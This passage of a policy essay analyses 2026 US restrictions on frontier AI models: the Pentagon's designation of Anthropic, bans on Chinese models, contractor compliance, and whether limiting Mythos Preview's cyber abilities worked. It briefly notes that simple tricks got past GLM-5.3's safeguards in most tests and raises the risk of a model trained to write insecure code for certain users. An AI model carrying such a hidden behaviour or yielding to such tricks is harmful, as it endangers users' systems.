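Henderson has the better argument on the meaning of "manipulate". Every developer shapes its model by training it, so on the majority's reading any AI supplier that rejected a contract term could qualify as a risk. The Pentagon already has a simpler remedy: it can buy from another supplier. The majority's best reply is that a contractor may build Claude into its own product, so the Pentagon could still depend on Claude without buying it directly. That would justify a rule about subcontractors, but the Pentagon could write one without calling the supplier a security threat.

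On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, it warned of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

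| | Section 3252 | FASCSA (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | National security systems | Work on Pentagon contracts |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |
| In force in late 2026 | No | Yes, with a request for rehearing |

### Bans on Chinese models

Governments have mostly restricted Chinese models by banning them from official devices. In February 2025 Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal bodies to remove the products, apps and web services of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Texas and New York banned DeepSeek from state devices at about the same time.

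A device ban makes sense for an app that sends users' questions to servers in China, but less sense for open weights that an American company runs on its own computers, because the developer never receives the questions. The remaining danger is that the developer may have trained the model to behave badly in some circumstances, for example by writing insecure code for certain users. The Pentagon has a similar worry about future versions of Claude, although a company that downloads open weights can keep running the same version for as long as it likes.

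On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed going further by barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They also want to build up American open models. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as companies using Chinese models, and warned that removing the models later would take years. Their report has no legal force, so Congress or the agencies would have to act on it.

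One objection to these orders is their cost. Companies chose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, and a contractor that had to switch would pay for the new model and for retesting everything built on the old one. The chairs' warning about delay partly addresses this objection, since avoiding a model costs less than removing one. But the warning is a better argument for restricting new systems than for making companies rebuild old ones immediately.

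Enforcement would be harder. Anyone can download a model, retrain it, rename it and put it inside a product, and the buyer may never learn where it came from. A contractor's programmer using a coding tool may not know which model writes the code. The government could require contractors to certify that they use no Chinese models, but it would have few ways to check. The rule would mainly restrict careful companies, as with the rules on access from Hong Kong.

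### What China restricts

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued China's main rule on generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. If a foreign service doesn't comply with Chinese law, article 20 requires the Cyberspace Administration to have other bodies take technical measures against it, which can mean blocking it.

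Article 2 exempts organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so the measures don't forbid a Chinese bank's programmers to use a foreign model internally. But China's data laws restrict what the programmers may send abroad. If they gave customers' records to a model hosted in Virginia, the bank would have to meet the legal conditions for exporting personal information. American developers' own rules about their customers' ownership and location may be the stricter limit in practice.

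China doesn't appear to have a general rule against foreigners using its models, and many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Since 2020, China's list of technologies that companies need permission to export has included some AI technology, such as personalised recommendation systems. The government could use similar controls to stop a future release, but it couldn't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

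### How a contractor can check whether a ban applies

A contractor may receive several requests about the same model. Mayer Brown found in July that Pentagon offices were sending different forms with different deadlines, and that large contractors were adding their own. Some requests went further than the contract allowed. Mayer Brown's advice predates the two final rulings, but most of it still applies because the FASCSA designation remains in force.

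1. **Find the legal basis.** The request should identify a contract, a clause and an order. If it doesn't, the contractor should ask the contracting officer, or the company that sent it, to supply them.
2. **Read the contract.** Clauses 52.204-29 and 52.204-30 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rules, put FASCSA into effect. Clause 252.239-7018 of the Pentagon's supplement does the same for section 3252. Without any of these, a contractor may have no duty to remove anything.
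3. **Look for an order.** The government lists exclusion orders on SAM.gov, its contracting website. In the spring it had not issued one against Anthropic under FASCSA, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A contractor should therefore ask whether the request relies on such an order or on the Pentagon's own designation.
4. **Sort each use of the model.** It may help to perform the contract, run a business system that supports federal work, or serve only commercial customers. The clauses are mainly concerned with the first.
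5. **Search for built-in models.** Subscriptions are easy to find in the accounts. The National Law Review also advises checking business software and cloud services that rely on Claude behind the scenes. The contractor should ask each supplier which models its product uses, including as a fallback, and whether it can turn them off.
6. **Ask the subcontractors.** Clause 52.204-30 applies to subcontractors at every level, Mayer Brown explained in March. A contractor needs an answer from a subcontractor's own suppliers too.
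7. **Report on time.** Under the same clause, a contractor that finds a covered use has three business days to report it, and then ten to explain how it will deal with the problem.
8. **Certify only what the company has checked.** Some forms cite the False Statements Act, so a careless answer can bring criminal liability. A safer answer states which contracts and systems the company searched.

The bank with the travel-card contract might have 200 software products. Of these, 30 might support that contract, and four of those 30 might use Claude. The bank has to deal with only those four. If it signed a form promising that the whole company was free of Anthropic's products, it would have to search all 200 and replace Claude in branches that have nothing to do with the Pentagon.

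The time allowed to replace a model depends on the order and the contract. The Pentagon's general deadline for Anthropic passed on 29 September, so a contractor that discovers Claude in covered work now shouldn't assume it has another 180 days. It should ask for a written deadline, or for a waiver if it can't replace the model without interrupting the work. It should also record the cost and delay, because these may entitle it to a higher price or more time.

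### How a ban on use differs from a ban on supply

A ban on using a model makes sense when officials fear that the model or its maker might harm the user, whereas a ban on supplying it makes sense when they fear what users might do with it. Anthropic faced both in June 2026, when the Pentagon was removing its products because it considered them unreliable and Commerce was keeping its best models from foreigners because they were too capable. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a model can be both capable and unreliable. But Lin noted that the government's work with Anthropic on Mythos was odd given its claim that the company was a potential saboteur.

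Only Anthropic had to act to obey the June export order, and it cut everyone off that evening. The Pentagon's ban requires thousands of contractors to find out what their software contains. They got months to do it, and other customers could keep using Claude. A ban on use is therefore slower, and it is also less complete because some contractors will unknowingly certify wrongly. For open weights that are already public, however, only a ban on use, of the two, can still have much effect.

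A company also has different grounds for challenging each kind of ban in court. Lin found that the section 3252 designation was arbitrary and that the Pentagon had not followed the required steps. Anthropic couldn't have used either argument against the June letter, because Congress has exempted export controls from court review on those grounds.

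## Judging whether the restrictions work

People defend limits on frontier models for three reasons: they delay attackers, they give defenders time to repair software, and they help the United States keep its lead over China. Each aim has a sign that an outsider can measure, at least roughly:

- **Delay** is the time between the restricted release and the day attackers can get a comparable model that no provider controls, which in practice means an open-weight one.
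- **Repair** is the number of serious flaws that defenders fix in that time, counting only fixes that users have installed.
- **National lead** is the time between the best American model and the first Chinese model to match it.

An assessor must then weigh these gains against the harm to users who lose access. A control can also do well on one aim and badly on another. Keeping a model from a German software company might delay an attacker slightly, but it also leaves flaws in the company's software for longer.

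### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the overall gap between open-weight and closed models on a single index of general ability. For each open-weight model, it counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored as well and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Kimi K3, Moonshot's earlier model, was 95 days behind when its weights came out. About three months is therefore a fair overall figure. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses a different index and reports a slightly longer average.

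The gap in cybersecurity is about twice as long. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The scores come from the research group Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, which combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI, 2026).

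The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on an earlier model, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks. For models released in the first nine months of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months between open-weight and frontier models, so the gap has narrowed on its tests.

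### The head start from Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners on 7 April 2026. Adding the gap to that date gives a rough estimate of when an attacker could have had an equally capable model.

Open-weight models may take longer than usual to match Mythos Preview, because it was an unusually big advance. Epoch AI estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, with a likely range of three to 13 months. An open-weight model that followed the old trend would need those seven months on top of the usual lag to catch up.

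| Gap used | Length | An open-weight model matches Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ability (Raschka) | About 3 months | Early July 2026 |
| Cyber ability (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Cyber ability (Lee and Barry) | 6 to 7 months | October to November 2026 |
| AISI's gap plus the seven-month jump | 11 to 14 months | March to June 2027 |

The early July estimate looked good at first. In mid-July, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which rivalled the public American models on at least one independent test. But it was probably worse at hacking than GLM-5.3, which came out a month later and ranked first among open-weight models in Lee and Barry's assessment. Even GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models on their measure. The overall gap is therefore a poor guide to whether a restriction intended to protect cybersecurity is working.

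GLM-5.3 is the better test of the estimates. Z.ai announced it in mid-August and published the weights later that month, after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the CyberGym test, above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That result means little, because Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, with the best models already scoring close to the maximum. GLM-5.3 scored below both American models on ExploitBench, a harder test of exploit writing.

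Researchers at Anthropic concluded in late September that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its April warning was right and that a free competitor is dangerous. The security firm Irregular was less impressed, as GLM-5.3 completed three of its 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, which was the best result so far for an openly available model but behind the leaders (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Counting back Lee and Barry's six to seven months from late August would put GLM-5.3 only at the level of January or February,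 before Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 had probably come close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but not at carrying out a long attack alone. That makes the head start a little under five months for exploits and longer for complete attacks.

### How much of the delay the government added

Most of this head start came from a decision Anthropic made in April without a government order. Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public. The June export order then kept Fable 5 from users for less than three weeks, and the request to OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by 13 days. The export order covered Mythos 5 but not Mythos Preview, and according to Epoch AI, Mythos 5 was only modestly better on cyber tests.

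The government might answer that it needed those weeks to protect its own systems, as an official said at the time. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 24 June that tests with Mythos had found flaws in such systems. If officials fixed the worst of them before Fable 5 came back, the order may have been more useful than its length suggests. Officials have not published a count of the flaws they fixed, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

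### Flaws found and fixed

The first partners were very successful at finding flaws, with a total of more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic reported that Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

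Public records show a similar jump. According to Epoch AI, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's usage credits also paid for more searching, which may explain part of the increase. Epoch AI thinks that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

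Nobody has published how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws have been fixed. The best public record instead covers flaws that Anthropic's models found in open-source software. The table compares the May figures, from Anthropic's update and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), with Anthropic's (2026) figures for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
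| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share has doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch still rose from 1,499 to 4,458. In the 23 weeks between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate of patching, clearing the backlog would take almost four years, though the actual time could differ because many reports are recent and some will turn out to be false alarms. More than 3,000 reports went to maintainers without an outside check, often at the maintainers' request.

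Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. An average taken so early can only include flaws that had already been patched, so it leaves out those that take longer to patch.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is more critical. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, with just 15 new ones in the two months to 2 November. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains most of the difference between 217 and 629. The lower figure covers flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the higher one includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The higher figure better measures how many flaws have been repaired. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, but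 VulnCheck's main complaint still holds, because 629 is a small part of 5,087.

People cannot check and fix flaws as fast as they are found. Of the 37,966 possible flaws, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376, and they confirmed 94% of those. Some maintainers asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), a programmer who writes as pancake describes receiving 372 reports at once about radare2, a program of over a million lines that pancake maintains alone as a hobby. The reports were excellent, and pancake spotted no false positives. But under the project's own rules, it should fix and disclose any known flaw within 24 hours.

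Other maintainers got less from the reports. The team behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, has so far rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity. Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so new flaws were probably hard to find.

Companies repair their own code much faster. In three weeks, Claude Security customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, an unrestricted model that anyone could buy.

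A published fix can help attackers until users install it. Open-source projects usually publish corrected code before their users receive the update, so an attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong, and attack anyone who hasn't updated. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this with Firefox, producing working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that had not yet reached users. An assessor should therefore count installed patches, although neither Anthropic nor VulnCheck can see them.

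### The national lead

It is harder to tell whether the restrictions protect the American lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese, so Raschka's figures are also a rough measure of the lead, though a Chinese company might have a better unreleased model. The lag was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. Two models are too few to show a trend, but they give no sign that the lead grew after the restrictions began.

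Raschka counts from the day a closed model becomes publicly available, so delaying an American model's public release makes the American lead look shorter. If Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 two weeks later, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro would have been 50 days behind instead of 64. Officials who want to show progress should also measure from the first restricted release.

Restricting a model could protect the American lead if it stopped Chinese developers from training on the model's answers, but the public versions are still on sale and are nearly as useful for this purpose. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes Pukar Hamal, chief executive of SecurityPal AI, who thinks the lead depends on chips and data, which American companies have more of. If Hamal is right, limits on who may use a finished model have little effect on the lead either way.

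### What the restrictions cost

The clearest harm is lost service. The June order took Fable 5 away from users for 11 working days. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the total loss, but the calculation is simple. Suppose one million people used the model for paid work, their time was worth $60 an hour, and each lost 15 minutes a day by switching to another model. The loss would be 1,000,000 × 0.25 × 11 × $60, or $165 million. If the order had a 1% chance of preventing a major attack, it would justify that loss only if the attack would have done at least $16.5 billion of damage. At a 10% chance, $1.65 billion would be enough. Every input except the 11 days is invented, but an official who imposes such an order should be able to supply better ones.

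Product delays do less harm. Customers waited about two weeks for GPT-5.6 and for Gemini 4 Carbon, and most could use an earlier model in the meantime. A delay matters more to a company that has promised its own customers a feature that depends on the new model.

Some users have moved to models that nobody can withdraw. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article by an AI researcher, reports that other researchers kept using GLM-5.2 for weeks after its release because it was fast and had "no rollbacks". It is hard to tell how much the restrictions contributed, because open-weight models are also cheap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found one that scored two points below Fable 5 on a general index at 30% of the price, so a company might have switched anyway. But a sudden suspension gives managers a reason to look for alternatives, and they may not switch back when it ends.

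The restrictions also give an advantage to the organisations that get access, even if those organisations are chosen impartially. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to this arrangement, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too. Z.ai was promoting its product, but the complaint is fair. Radare2's maintainer got Mythos's findings only after Anthropic opened a free scanning service to open-source projects in October, six months after the first partners got the model.

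### What nobody can know

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview without restrictions, so nobody can compare the results with those of an unrestricted release. A summer with little harm might mean that the restrictions worked or that the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared.

GPT-5.5's launch is weaker evidence against the restrictions than sceptics suggest. The model seemed about as capable as Mythos Preview on many tests, and OpenAI's launch of it caused no catastrophe. But some of the early tests used a less capable, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others were too easy to separate the two models. On harder tests, the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. GPT-5.5's general version also came with safeguards.

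GLM-5.3 offers a better comparison, because anyone with suitable computers has been able to run it since late August. If attacks that rely on new exploits rise sharply in the following year, the earlier delay probably helped. But a victim usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote an exploit, and someone who runs a model privately leaves no records with a provider. VulnCheck has found attackers using only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. Defenders may have fixed the flaws in time, or the flaws may never have been much use to attackers.

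The start of the delay is also uncertain. Outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and a foreign intelligence service that did the same would have kept it secret.

### The case for restricting access

Anthropic has made the strongest argument for a restricted release. In its May update, it said that other companies would soon have equally capable models, and that nobody yet had safeguards good enough to prevent serious misuse. If such a model were released without them, almost anyone could attack flawed software cheaply. On this argument, the people who maintain the most important software should have the model first. AISI similarly describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time" for defenders.

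The evidence supports the first half of this argument well. Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, and attackers had no comparable open-weight model for nearly five months. The prediction was also right, since Z.ai then released a model with weak safeguards.

Delaying wider access to a model helps organisations that can repair their own software. Mozilla used the time to fix hundreds of flaws in a browser that many people use. Delay helps much less with software that volunteers maintain. More than 4,000 reported flaws have no patch, and at the rate of the past six months, another month would add about 100 patches. Each extra month achieves little when repair is this slow, although slow repair is often given as a reason to extend a restriction. Paying people to write and check patches would probably help more than a longer restriction.

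### The case against

Tom Uren, who writes a security newsletter, argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that restricting Mythos had become pointless because open-weight models had closed the gap. He agreed with Western cybersecurity agencies that the abilities could no longer be kept from attackers. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, adds that criminals don't need the best model. Much of their work is moving through a victim's network and staying there, and a model they run privately can help with all of it.

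Uren's claim came too early. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models", and AISI's test results support that judgment. By the end of August, Uren's claim was much closer to the truth, at least for exploit writing.

Saxe's point is more lasting because it doesn't depend on the size of the gap. An attacker who needs only the skill of Opus 4.6 has had a cheaper open-weight substitute since June. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6. Restricting the best models does nothing against this attacker, but it can still matter against someone attacking a well-defended target, where the difference between the best and second-best models may decide whether the attack works.

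The economic argument comes from David Sacks, who warned that the United States could lose its lead by adopting rules that other countries ignore. A two-week delay is too short to support this warning, and American models still led in December. The argument would be much stronger against reviews that lasted months, because the overall American lead is only about three months.

On this evidence, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview was reasonable in April. It did the public little harm, since nobody lost a service they already had, and it gave large software makers several useful months. The June order looks much worse. It added less than three weeks of delay, interrupted defenders as well as everyone else, and responded to results that weaker models could reproduce. Only undisclosed repairs to government systems could change that judgement much.

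Since late August there has been little reason to restrict a model just because it writes exploits as well as Mythos Preview did. The case for restricting newer models such as Mythos 5.2 is stronger, because no open-weight model has matched them yet. A government could handle both cases by setting a review date for each restriction when it starts. If the first review came after four months, AISI's shortest gap, a restriction that began on 7 April would have been reviewed on 7 August, a week before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Testers would then compare the restricted model with the best open-weight model every month, and the restriction would end when the two were about equal.
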